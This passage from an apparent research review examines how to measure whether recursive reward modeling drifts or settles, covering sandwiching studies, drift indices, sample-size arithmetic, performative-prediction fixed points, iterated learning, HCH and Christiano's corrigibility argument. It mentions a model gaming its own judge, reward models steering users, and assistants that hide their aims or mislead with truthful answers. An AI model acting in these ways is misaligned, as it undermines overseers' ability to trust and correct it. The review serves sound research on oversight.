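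The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. But in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Asking which of two outputs is better therefore seems safer than asking whether one is acceptable. We can't tell from the votes whether people had raised their standards or had become better at noticing real flaws, which would be an improvement.

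Chen and colleagues removed most of the shift by estimating it from votes on other models that had not changed, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A recursion could do something similar by mixing stored outputs from the first level, unlabeled, into each new batch. However, subtracting the change measured on old outputs would also remove any distortion that the assistant causes in old and new outputs alike. The correction should therefore come from people who have never used the assistant.

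### Sandwiching: experts as the reference

In a sandwiching experiment, the model is more capable than the non-experts supervising it but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and the experts then judge how well the non-experts did. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported a first, simplified version. When the design is applied to a recursion, the experts stand in for the user's reflective intent.

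Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable model. Some questions came from specialized exams, and others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
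| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Assistance closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the stories, so most of the change in people's verdicts was improvement. On the exam questions, confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than accuracy did. Even at the highest possible confidence, participants' combined answers were right only 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the stories.

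The experiment was small and departed from the full design. Each of the two tasks had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues dropped the best participant from each because those two people outperformed the model without help. Answer keys replaced the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which let them learn when to trust the model. Users in a real recursion wouldn't get that feedback.

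Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found less benefit. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on subjects such as medicine and contract law, and chose the questions so that the model's first answer was right exactly three times out of four. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after consulting the model, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its first answer. People ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the first answer was wrong, but they did so by probing the model and weighing what they learned in only 40 of them. A sandwiching test should therefore compare assisted people's accuracy with the accuracy of always accepting the model's first answer, as well as with that of unaided people.

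Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2022 exam data. People who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right, which suggests that some of the original gain came from the simple strategy of answering when you know and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy works less well as models become able to answer everything their users can. A good result at one level is therefore weak evidence about the next, and anyone running a recursion would need to repeat the test with each new assistant.

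The test is more informative if people give a verdict both before and after they get help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) did this with claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not change significantly among those who consulted a single adviser (51.25% before, 48.75% after). However, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so this was a harder test than consulting an assistant that is usually right.

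Sandwiching also works for tasks without an answer key. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses it for writing software requirements. A non-expert guides the model, and an expert who took no part in the writing evaluates the result. In a recursion, the experts' verdicts have to stay out of the training data, or the system could learn to satisfy the experts on the tested cases while drifting on the rest.

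### Parallel chains

A team can also run the recursion several times from the same starting point, with different assistants or random seeds. If the runs end with different standards, the user's intent can't explain the difference, because it was the same in every run.

The rate at which two chains disagree also sets a minimum for their average error rate. Suppose they give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 10% of tasks, and each task has one right verdict (though reflective intent may not always be that definite). One chain must be wrong on each of those tasks, so their average error rate is at least 5%. Agreement doesn't show that the chains are right, since both may be wrong together.

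Shared errors are common enough to matter. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes five AI reviews of a function that used the wrong interpolation method. All five missed this, raised a question about sorting instead, and declared the function correct. Nothing in the code stated which method was right, so more reviews of the same kind would not have helped. For other planted bugs, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model family, which is a reason to use assistants from different developers.

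Using judges from different developers does not guarantee that they will catch drift. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a model trained against its own judge. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy on hidden answers stayed at 20%, and judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors.

Each kind of assistant also needs several runs, because a difference between two single chains could come from the seed alone. Some of the judge-selected runs described earlier moved in opposite directions when only the seed differed.

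### Automatic drift scores

Human checks are slow, so some researchers compute a drift score from the text itself. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, had a model revise its answers for up to 20 cycles and compared each version with the initial one. Their Goal Drift Index combines four distances:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary.

The meaning term compares numerical representations of two answers. The distribution term tracks how a whole set of recent answers has shifted, the structure term covers features such as length and lists, and the vocabulary term compares word frequencies. The weights and the alarm threshold of 0.44 came from 18 calibration tasks on which people had labeled drift.

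None of the four distances measures whether the new answer is better. Suppose a code review grows from one line to a page because it now explains a real bug. With illustrative distances of 0.2 for meaning, 0.3 for distribution, 0.8 for structure and 0.4 for vocabulary, the index is 0.38, close to the alarm threshold. If another review changes only "safe" to "unsafe", all four distances and the index could be near 0.02, even though the change could reverse the user's verdict.

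Distance and quality were also only loosely related in the results. Code quality rose by 18.3% at an average index of 0.320, while truthfulness rose by only 3.8% at a higher index of 0.354. The truthfulness tasks produced 170 violations of the team's rules, more than half of them fabrications, although the average index stayed below the threshold. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index can miss a problem already present in the initial model. The index would be more useful for choosing which outputs people should examine than for deciding whether the recursion has drifted.

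### When experts can't judge the task either

Sandwiching requires experts who are better than the system. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this kind of oversight is needed for tasks that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate. It asks what an overseer should do when a system trained this way appears to misbehave, since by then the overseer may be the one who is mistaken.

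Expert errors hide real changes even when they are random. On yes-or-no questions, if experts are right with probability a, the system is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

ap + (1 − a)(1 − p).

Suppose the system improves from 80% to 90% correct. Its agreement with experts who are right 95% of the time rises from 77% to 86%. If the experts are right 60% of the time, agreement rises from 56% to 58%, and if they are right 50% of the time, it doesn't change.

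Errors that the experts share with the recursion are worse, because they can make drift look like progress. Chen and colleagues show that if a bias inflates the recursion's own scores and the outside check shares a fraction λ of that bias, the measured gain is too high by λ times the growth in the bias. If the bias grows by 10 points and λ is 0.5, the measured gain includes 5 points of improvement that did not happen. λ would probably be higher if the experts could keep up only by using the recursion's own assistant.

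Partial expertise can extend the reference somewhat. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) observes that a specialist who can't find the right answer can often still rule out a wrong one. Suppose each question has four options and specialists rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. Each wrong answer a system gives then has a one-in-three chance of being the option ruled out, so a system that chooses ruled-out options 10% of the time is wrong about 30% of the time and has an accuracy of about 70%. This estimate needs nearly four times as many labels as an ordinary answer key for the same precision, and the method works only for questions with a fixed list of options, which excludes tasks like judging a novel.

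### How many judgments a comparison needs

Small shifts take a lot of data to detect. For two groups of independent verdicts with agreement near 50%, the number needed in each group is about

n = 3.92/δ²,

where δ is the shift, written as a fraction. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance).

| Shift to detect | Verdicts per group |
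|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 20 points | 100 |

The weak experts above turned a 10-point improvement into a 2-point one, which raises the requirement from a few hundred verdicts to nearly 10,000.

The same arithmetic is a strong reason to compare each level with the start as well as with the previous level. Suppose each level adds 2 points of drift, none of it fades, and the team collects 1,000 verdicts per level. Each comparison with the previous level has about a 15% chance of detecting the change, however long the recursion runs. A comparison with the start has about a 95% chance of detecting the drift by the fourth level, when it has reached 8 points, and is almost certain to detect it by the tenth. The comparison with the previous level is still useful for finding which update caused a sudden jump.

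Judging the same items under both conditions reduces the number of items needed. If 10% of verdicts differ, with 6% moving one way and 4% the other, detecting the 2-point shift takes about 2,000 items instead of 9,800 per group. Verdicts from one person tend to resemble each other, so thousands of verdicts from four people provide much less information than the same number of independent verdicts, which is the basis for the table. Repeated testing also raises the chance of false alarms. Ten independent tests at 5% significance have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing each at 0.5% lowers that chance to about 5% but requires about 70% more verdicts.

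*AskALCF* (2026), which describes a self-improving support system for supercomputer users, shows how little a small reference set can establish. The team checked changes to the system's diagnostic tool against a fixed set of expert labels. On 52 cases kept out of development, the number of verdicts that matched the experts' labels rose from 35 to 40. Even if the changes corrected five verdicts and spoiled none, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

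Selecting for high scores also favors lucky errors, as it did with reward models. Chen and colleagues calculate that a process that tests 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far will keep about four on average. Those changes would show no average gain on tasks that weren't used to select them.

AI systems that assess their own changes may not account for noise. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models rewrote their own instructions and recorded why they kept each version or stopped. The models did not mention in any of the 631 notes that an apparent difference might be noise. In a blind comparison, none of the 20 GPT-4o rewrites tested was reliably better than the version it replaced.

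### How often studies keep the standard fixed

Chen and colleagues reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Most of these systems revise their instructions, code or weights without assisted human judgments, but the measurement problem is similar. Only 39 studies (43%) checked results outside the development process across rounds or at scheduled checkpoints, and 10 (11%) reported both development and outside scores for the same rounds. Twenty (22%) checked two or more complete reruns. In 14 studies the system changed its own evaluator, and 8 of those reported no fixed outside reference for the changes.

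An AI assistant did most of the coding for the review. In a random sample that people checked, 45% of the self-described recursive studies tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, compared with 60% in the full set, so the full-set figures may make the field look better than it is.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the initial, intermediate and final versions on the same reference tasks and, when the evaluator changes, having both the old and new evaluators score the same stored versions. Recursive reward modeling changes the evaluator at every level because the user gets a new assistant. A team could have comparable groups of users judge the same stored outputs, one group with the old assistant and one with the new. If approval is 60% with the old assistant and 64% with the new one, the 4-point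 rise can't be due to the outputs. Experts can then examine the outputs on which the groups differ and say which verdicts were right.

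## Finding out whether the recursion settles

We can treat one level of the recursion as a map, a rule that turns the current standard of judgment into the next one. A fixed point is a standard that the map leaves unchanged. In the drift model, if the user would approve 60% of novels, the carry-over s is 0.5 and the added bias b is 0.02, the fixed point is 64%. It differs from the user's own view by b/(1 − s), which here is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Real training may have no fixed point, several, or one it never reaches.

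### What could have a fixed point

The systems themselves usually can't settle, because their tasks change from one level to the next. For example, a model that summarizes plots can't be an unchanged copy of one that finds passages.

The standard behind the judgments could still stay the same. For example, if users at two successive levels both treat a plot hole as three times as serious as clumsy dialogue, that part of the standard has settled.

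A model can also have a fixed point if it plays all the roles, as in the joint training that Leike and colleagues suggested. Each round then takes one set of weights and returns another, while the roles stay the same.

In both cases, the map must also stay the same at every level. If users rely on the assistant more with each level, the map changes, and a standard that one level leaves unchanged may shift at the next.

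### Maps that bring standards closer together

A map is a contraction if it always shrinks the distance between two standards by at least a fixed proportion. If two assistants would approve 80% and 50% of novels, the drift model with the numbers above gives standards of 72% and 57% after one level, and 68% and 60.5% after two. The gap halves at each level, from 30 points to 15 to 7.5, and both standards approach 64%.

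A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the map leads there from any starting point (Banach's fixed-point theorem). So if the recursion is a contraction, the first assistant affects how long it takes to settle but not where it settles.

A fixed point can exist without a contraction. In the 1950s, the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon asked whether a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. They showed that if the forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it causes (explained in the survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023).

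But repeated correction may never reach that forecast. Suppose that when a traffic service predicts that x% of drivers will take a certain road, (100 − x)% take it. A forecast of 50% would come true. But if the service starts at 80% and always publishes the last outcome as its next forecast, it will alternate between 80% and 20% forever. A recursion could overcorrect in a similar way if users who noticed an assistant's preference for long novels began to rate long novels lower.

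### Retraining on data that the model influences

Predictions that affect what they predict are called performative. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which a developer can expect a predictive model to settle when it is repeatedly retrained on data it has influenced. An assistant that sways the verdicts used to train its successor creates the same kind of loop.

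Their condition is

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The researchers measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. The loss is the error that training minimizes, and γ is its least curvature, so when γ is large, the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from their best values. β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.

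If the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. The best fit is where the slope is zero, and because the curvature is at least γ, the best fit moves by at most εβ/γ. Retraining is therefore a contraction if εβ/γ is below 1. The distance to the stable point falls below 1% of its original size within 7 rounds if εβ/γ is 0.5, and within 44 rounds if it is 0.9.

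In the simple case of the drift model, β equals γ when training minimizes squared error. The sensitivity then equals the carry-over, so the condition becomes s < 1.

Even if the model affects the data only weakly, retraining may not settle unless the other assumptions also hold. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line. However weakly the model affects the data, retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever unless it starts at 0. In another example, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. No prediction is stable there, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0.

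Limited data also keeps a recursion moving. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) analyze a model that shifts only the average of its data. If each round uses the same number of samples, the variance around the stable point approaches 1/(1 − s²) times the variance from one round's sampling, where s is the share of the model's change that passes into the data. The typical error is 15% larger than one round's sampling error when s is 0.5, and 2.3 times as large when s is 0.9. So a standard that still varies between levels may already be as settled as that number of samples allows. Kabra and Patel show that the error approaches zero if the number of samples per round grows, even as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

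### Why a stable model may not be the best one

A stable model fits the data it produces better than any other model would fit those data. It can differ from the optimal model, which has the lowest error when we judge each model on the data that model would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With numbers chosen for illustration, suppose the chance of heads is 60% plus one fifth of the predicted chance. A prediction of 75% is stable because it makes the true chance 75%. But the prediction with the lowest average squared error is about 83%. It overstates the true chance, which is then about 77%, but its error is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because it makes the outcome more certain.

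In a recursion, a reward model could predict verdicts well by making the users easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error.

They also compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces give no reason to change it. A team can test for stability by running another level and checking whether the standard changes. But it can't use the same data to find out whether another standard would do better, because nobody has seen the verdicts it would lead to.

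Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so the two are close when the model's influence is weak. Kabra and Patel show that retraining can converge to a poor solution when the influence is strong. In their example, raising the model's output by one unit raises the data's mean by m and its spread by v. The error at the stable point is then 1 + v²/(1 − m)² times the lowest possible error. If m and v are both 0.1, the error is about 1% above the minimum. If both are 0.5, it is twice the minimum, even though retraining still converges.

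The gap disappears if the model shifts only the average. An assistant whose glowing summaries raised users' ratings and made users disagree more would shift both the average and the spread. Kabra and Patel can remove the gap by penalizing large parameter values, but a developer would first have to estimate the quantities that determine the right penalty.

### How reward training can break the condition

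Wolf and colleagues apply this theory to reward models in an appendix to their experiment with four rounds of RLHF. The policy is the system trained on a reward model's scores. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the policy's answers leaves it unchanged. It would then still fit the answers of a policy trained to exploit it.

The theorem assumes that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in those answers. Wolf and colleagues argue that policy optimization generally violates this assumption, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy.

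A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a policy starts out using two writing styles equally often, and the reward model scores the first style 0.001 higher. Training subtracts a penalty from this score for moving away from the initial policy, and in the experiment the penalty had a weight of 0.0001. A policy that fully maximized the score minus the penalty would use the first style 99.995% of the time. If the next reward model scored the second style 0.001 higher instead, that share would drop to 0.005%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the share would drop only from 50.25% to 49.75%.

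Real training stops well short of the maximum, so the actual swings would be smaller. Wolf and colleagues conclude only that the theorem no longer guarantees convergence at a steady rate. In their experiment, the average scores from the trained reward model and the reference model moved closer together over the rounds. But in every round, the full score distributions moved apart again once the policy was far from its starting point. The average can therefore settle while scores in unusual cases still change.

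Recursive reward modeling has another source of sensitivity because a user with a new assistant may judge the same answer differently, whereas the fixed reference model in the experiment always gave an answer the same score. The theorem also assumes curvature that neural networks generally lack, which would be a problem even if the policy responded smoothly.

### Convergence when a model rewards itself

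*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for a loop with no user. The model writes answers and rewards each one by the logarithm of the probability it gave that answer, so training makes likely answers even more likely.

The proof shows that κ, the average of 1/p over prompts, approaches a limit, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer to a prompt. If p is always 50%, κ is 2, and if p is always 1%, κ is 100. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by roughly 1/(1 + √(nc)), where n is the number of training examples per round and c is the lowest value of p for any prompt in any round. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples per round and a c of 0.01 would cut the distance to one eleventh each round.

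The proof assumes that the class of models under study contains the ideal result of each update, that c stays above zero, and that the favorite answer always leads the runner-up by some minimum margin. Much of the result depends on the assumption about c. Since κ can never exceed 1/c, assuming a minimum level of confidence in every round already rules out the worst failures.

The guarantee concerns the model's confidence in the answers it already ranks highest, whether or not they are right. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right answer 40%. If the penalty for changing the model has a weight of 1, the ideal update squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. Over three rounds, the wrong answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, while κ falls from 1.67 to 1.04, which counts as an improvement by this measure.

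A model that started with 60% on the right answer would become just as confident in it. The two models start 20 points apart and are 92 points apart after three rounds, so κ can contract while the standards move apart.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim to fit an outside preference. The model becomes internally consistent by rewarding what it already assigns high probability. They also present the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but in this example the initial error grows. A recursion where users mostly deferred to the assistant could show the same pattern, with successive assistants agreeing more and more with each other for reasons that have little to do with the user.

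### A steady signal under strong feedback

The condition ε < γ/β covers only weak influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also converge when the model's influence is strong, provided that part of the data doesn't depend on the model. In the simplest version,

next model = (a × signal + f × current model)/(1 + δ).

Here a is the strength of the signal, the part of the data that the model can't affect, and f is the strength of the feedback. The penalty δ shrinks all predictions toward zero. For positive feedback, retraining converges when f is less than 1 + δ. With f = 2, the distance to the fixed point doubles every round if there is no penalty, but shrinks by 60% if δ = 4. With f = 1 and no penalty, no fixed point exists, as in the drift model when the user contributes nothing.

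The penalty changes the scale of the predictions but preserves their order if feedback is equally strong everywhere. Preserving the order is often enough for a reward model, whose main job is to rank answers. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on how prominently a website displays an item and 10% on its quality, but repeated training still ends up ranking items by quality.

This is encouraging for recursions with a high carry-over, but the signal includes anything that recurs at every level, so retraining removes the first assistant's influence but keeps a bias that every level adds. Suppose the user's preference for good plots contributes 0.10 to each round of verdicts, and a constant bias toward length contributes 0.02. Training then settles on weights for plot and length in the ratio of 5 to 1, however strong the feedback is.

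The penalty can also reverse rankings when the assistant supplies more of the verdict on some works than on others. Suppose a user's own scores for two novels would be 0.6 and 0.8, but the assistant supplies 20% of the verdict on the first and 90% on the second. Without a penalty or an added bias, the scores settle at 0.6 and 0.8. With a penalty of δ = 0.5, they settle at 0.37 and 0.13. The penalty cuts a score most where the user contributes least, which is probably on the work they find hardest to check.

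Hardt also shows that a developer can work out the fixed point from three successive models. In the drift example, the approval rates after the first three levels were 62%, 63% and 63.5%. The second step is half the first, so the remaining steps add up to another 0.5 points and the limit is 64%. Such small steps are hard to measure because detecting a one-point change takes about 39,000 verdicts per level.

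The method also requires the signal and the feedback to stay constant. When they vary, the recursion may have no fixed point. But if the factor f/(1 + δ) stays below some fixed number less than 1, the effect of the starting model still fades.

### Chains of Bayesian learners

Iterated learning theory concerns chains in which each learner sees only a sample of what the previous one produced. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) recounts an experiment in which the first person saw 20 points scattered around a falling line and redrew them from memory for the next person. After nine repetitions, the points followed a rising line. People seem to expect two quantities to rise together, and the drawings came to reflect that expectation instead of the original data.

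Griffiths and Kalish (2007) explained such results mathematically in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. Each learner starts with the same prior, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing any data. After seeing some data, the learner updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by how likely the data would be under that hypothesis and rescaling them so they add up to 1. The learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, called the posterior, and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

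They proved that the chance of a late learner holding a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed and however much data each learner sees. A large group of learners who already hold hypotheses in the proportions given by the prior shows why. Each produces data for a successor, who guesses which hypothesis produced the data. Bayes' rule gives exactly the right odds for this group, so the successors hold hypotheses in the same proportions.

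The fixed point here is a set of proportions, so individual learners keep switching between hypotheses even after the proportions have settled. The theorem also requires that the chain can't get trapped, for instance by reaching a hypothesis that every later learner would copy.

Suppose learners choose between the user's standard, which rewards good plots, and one that rewards length. The prior gives the user's standard 30% and the length standard 70%. When a better-plotted novel competes with a longer one, a learner with the user's standard picks the better-plotted one 80% of the time, and a learner with the length standard picks it 20% of the time.

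The first learner has the user's standard and passes on one verdict. If the verdict favors plot, the next learner's probability for the user's standard is 0.3 × 0.8/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%. If the verdict favors length, that probability is 10%. The next learner therefore keeps the user's standard with probability 0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 52%.

The same method gives a 47.5% chance that a learner with the user's standard has a successor with the length standard, and a 20.4% chance of the reverse switch. If p is the share of learners with the user's standard, the switches balance when 0.475p = 0.204(1 − p). This gives p = 0.30, which is the prior.

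More verdicts slow the process without changing where it ends. The table shows the chance that a learner still has the user's standard:

| Verdicts passed on | Level 1 | Level 5 | Level 10 | Level 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 96% | 83% | 70% | 34% | 30% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 98% | 97% | 86% | 30% |

If each verdict were this informative, the prior would have little effect on a short recursion with thousands of verdicts per level. But if the two standards disagreed on only 1% of comparisons, about 20 of 2,000 verdicts would be informative. The prior could therefore come to determine the answers to rare questions, while answers to common ones stayed close to the user's view.

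The outcome also depends on how learners choose a hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish show that if learners always pick the most probable one, the result depends on the amount of data as well as the prior. In the example, 50% of such learners end up with the user's standard when each sees one verdict, but only 16% do when each sees ten. If the standard's prior were 15%, a single verdict could never make it the most probable hypothesis, and it would disappear at the first level. Ordinary training selects one model that fits well, so it may be closer to this case than to random sampling.

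### How fresh or growing data change the outcome

Chazelle and Wang found that a chain can preserve its original hypothesis forever if later learners see slightly more data. The number of samples only has to grow with the logarithm of the level. For the example above, their formula gives 55 verdicts at the first level, 80 at the tenth and 106 at the hundredth, which keeps the chance of holding the user's standard above 95% at every level.

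Fresh verdicts from the user also help. Suppose each learner in the example sees ten verdicts, and at one level in ten, chosen at random, all ten verdicts come directly from the user. The long-run share of learners with the user's standard then rises from 30% to about 75%.

Hardt obtains a similar result for language models trained on a mixture of real text and text from the latest model. If 10% of each training set is fresh real text, the gap between the model and the real text shrinks by 10% per round, so less than 1% of it remains after 44 rounds. The gap still shrinks to zero if the fresh share declines, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit, as it does when the share is 1/k in round k. If the share is 1/k² from the second round on, the gap levels off at half its original size.

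This condition ensures only that the influence of the starting model disappears. In the drift model, if the user's share is 1/k, drift from newly added bias still grows without limit.

Keeping all the old data greatly slows the process. If 10% of each addition is real and the developer never discards generated text, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1) over t rounds, so halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling labels from a fixed judge, but a pool of assisted judgments would also preserve old distortions.

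### Where trained networks depart from the theory

Language models can behave somewhat like the learners in these chains. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) told GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips, asked it to estimate the coin's chance of heads, and generated the next ten flips from its estimate. The chains started at 30%, 50% or 70%, but over 12 rounds most estimates moved close to 0% or 100%, much as human estimates do. Chains on other subjects, such as human lifespans and baking times, also settled within 12 rounds. But GPT-4's weights never changed, so these experiments don't test what happens when each model trains the next. Zhu and Griffiths also note that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners.

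In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) did change the weights. For ten generations, they trained each model on text from the previous one, restarting from the same base model each time, and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. With ordinary starting text, this score peaked at 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With highly regular starting text, it began at 0.52 and fell to 0.33. The similar final scores suggest that the base model pulled both runs toward the same level, but ten generations are too few to show that either run had settled.

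The structure lasted when the researchers kept the 70% of passages that did best on tests such as question answering, but not when they kept a random 70%. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem has no such selection step, whereas recursive reward modeling selects answers at every level. Guo and colleagues call the link between their experiment and iterated learning a structural correspondence and do not claim a mathematical equivalence.

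The assumption of a shared prior is also doubtful for a recursion. It comes closest to holding when every level restarts from the same base model. A larger base model may have a different prior, and a model that continues from its predecessor's weights starts with whatever that predecessor learned. Training can also get stuck, as when Roe and colleagues' models ended up repeating apologies or strings of emoji.

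Because of these departures, a team would learn more by testing for contraction directly. It could start two recursions from assistants with deliberately different standards and measure the gap between them after each level. If one assistant approves 80% of a reference set and the other 50%, about 350 verdicts from each recursion at each of two successive levels would give an 80% chance of detecting that the gap had halved. Measuring a one-point drift would take far more verdicts. The result would apply only to standards within the tested range, and the team would have to repeat the test at later levels because carry-over may rise.

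## Judging whether the settling point is what the user would endorse

A recursion can settle on a standard that the user would reject. In the earlier example, approval settled at 64% instead of the user's 60%. The drift model also depends on the assumption that the user's view matches their reflective intent. But real users haven't thought everything through, and good assistance should change some of their views. So a settled standard that differs from the user's first opinion could be better or worse than it.

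The process might settle on the user's reflective intent, or on a stable but different target, such as whatever wins approval. It might also have no well-defined end point, leaving the user with nothing to endorse.

### HCH and extended reflection

The hopeful answer starts from a thought experiment in Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano calls this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and considers it the best way he knows to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, although he says it has plenty of problems.

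To judge an 800-page novel, Hugh could ask one copy of himself whether the plot is consistent and another whether the characters develop. The copy checking the plot could ask other copies about single chapters. Each copy has a small job, but together they can do a lot of thinking. A commenter asked what a tree of copies could achieve with ten levels if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. The tree would do about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that, with the right person, this might be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, but said most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't long enough to become fluent even in calculus.

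HCH replaces one person's long reflection with many short ones. It approximates reflective intent only if long reflection can be divided this way without losing anything important, and if the person at each point in the tree is careful enough.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes HCH as a fixed point. Let Amp(M) be a person who answers questions with help from a model M. In a method called imitative amplification, developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M). If the process settles, then

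M = Amp(M),

and HCH satisfies this equation. Reaching it exactly would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time.

Recursive reward modeling trains systems to win approval rather than to imitate, so it is closer to max-HCH, Christiano's variant of HCH in which a system gives whatever output gets the highest rating from a person who consults the same kind of system. He thought max-HCH could probably be as capable as the learning method behind it, but he didn't know whether it would keep reflecting the person's judgment. A more guarded person makes the system safer but less capable.

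### Why errors might correct themselves

Every copy of Hugh is perfect, but trained assistants will sometimes misunderstand their users. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) gives a reason to expect these errors to shrink. He calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed about what it does and leaves them in control.

Suppose a system has a slightly wrong picture of what its user wants, and it helps build its successor. If it pursued its own goals, it would pass on the error, which would persist or grow. A corrigible system would instead try to build a successor that serves the user's preferences. It wouldn't need an exact picture of those preferences, because even a rough one would include the user's desire to have it improved. Christiano concludes that many imperfect systems would end up somewhere acceptable. He calls this range of systems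 a basin of attraction, a set of starting points from which a process leads to the same place.

He extends the argument to people working with assistants. The values of the combined system may drift as it becomes more capable, but it will keep correcting the drift unless the drift is large enough to destroy corrigibility. This would help the induction argument a great deal, because each level would only have to preserve a yes-or-no property, so small losses would not add up.

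For recursive reward modeling, the argument works only if the first assistant really tries to help the user notice its mistakes, rather than just appearing to, and understands the user well enough to predict what they would object to. Christiano thinks the second condition is fairly easy to meet, since predicting that people don't want to be lied to doesn't require a detailed theory of human values.

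Training at every later level has to produce another system that is corrigible, even on inputs unlike its training data. Christiano grants that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against failures of this kind. The user also has to recognize an error when the assistant points it out, and the drift must stay too small to push the system out of the basin.

The drift model shows why the width of the basin matters. The earlier checker removed 20% of the accumulated drift at each level, which kept it below 0.08. But suppose correction works only while the inherited drift is below 0.05, because a more distorted assistant treats the user's complaints as mistakes. Drift reaches 0.054 at level 5, correction stops, and each later level adds the full 0.02. After ten levels, drift is 0.15 instead of 0.07. A basin therefore protects the recursion only if it is wider than the drift that would build up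 inside it. Christiano gives no estimate of its width and calls his argument "not at all formal".

Christiano suggested a way to test whether an assistant is corrigible in the comments on *The limits of corrigibility* (Stuart Armstrong, 2018). The user asks the assistant what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it answers that it wants the user to believe X, the user can object, and a corrigible assistant will change its behavior. If it hides its aim, further questions will probably expose contradictions unless it tells an elaborate set of lies. Christiano hoped that such questions would cleanly separate assistants that accept correction from those that work hard to avoid it. Armstrong replied that truthful answers can also mislead. For example, an assistant that was influencing what someone put in their will could truthfully say it was helping them write the will as well as they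 could.

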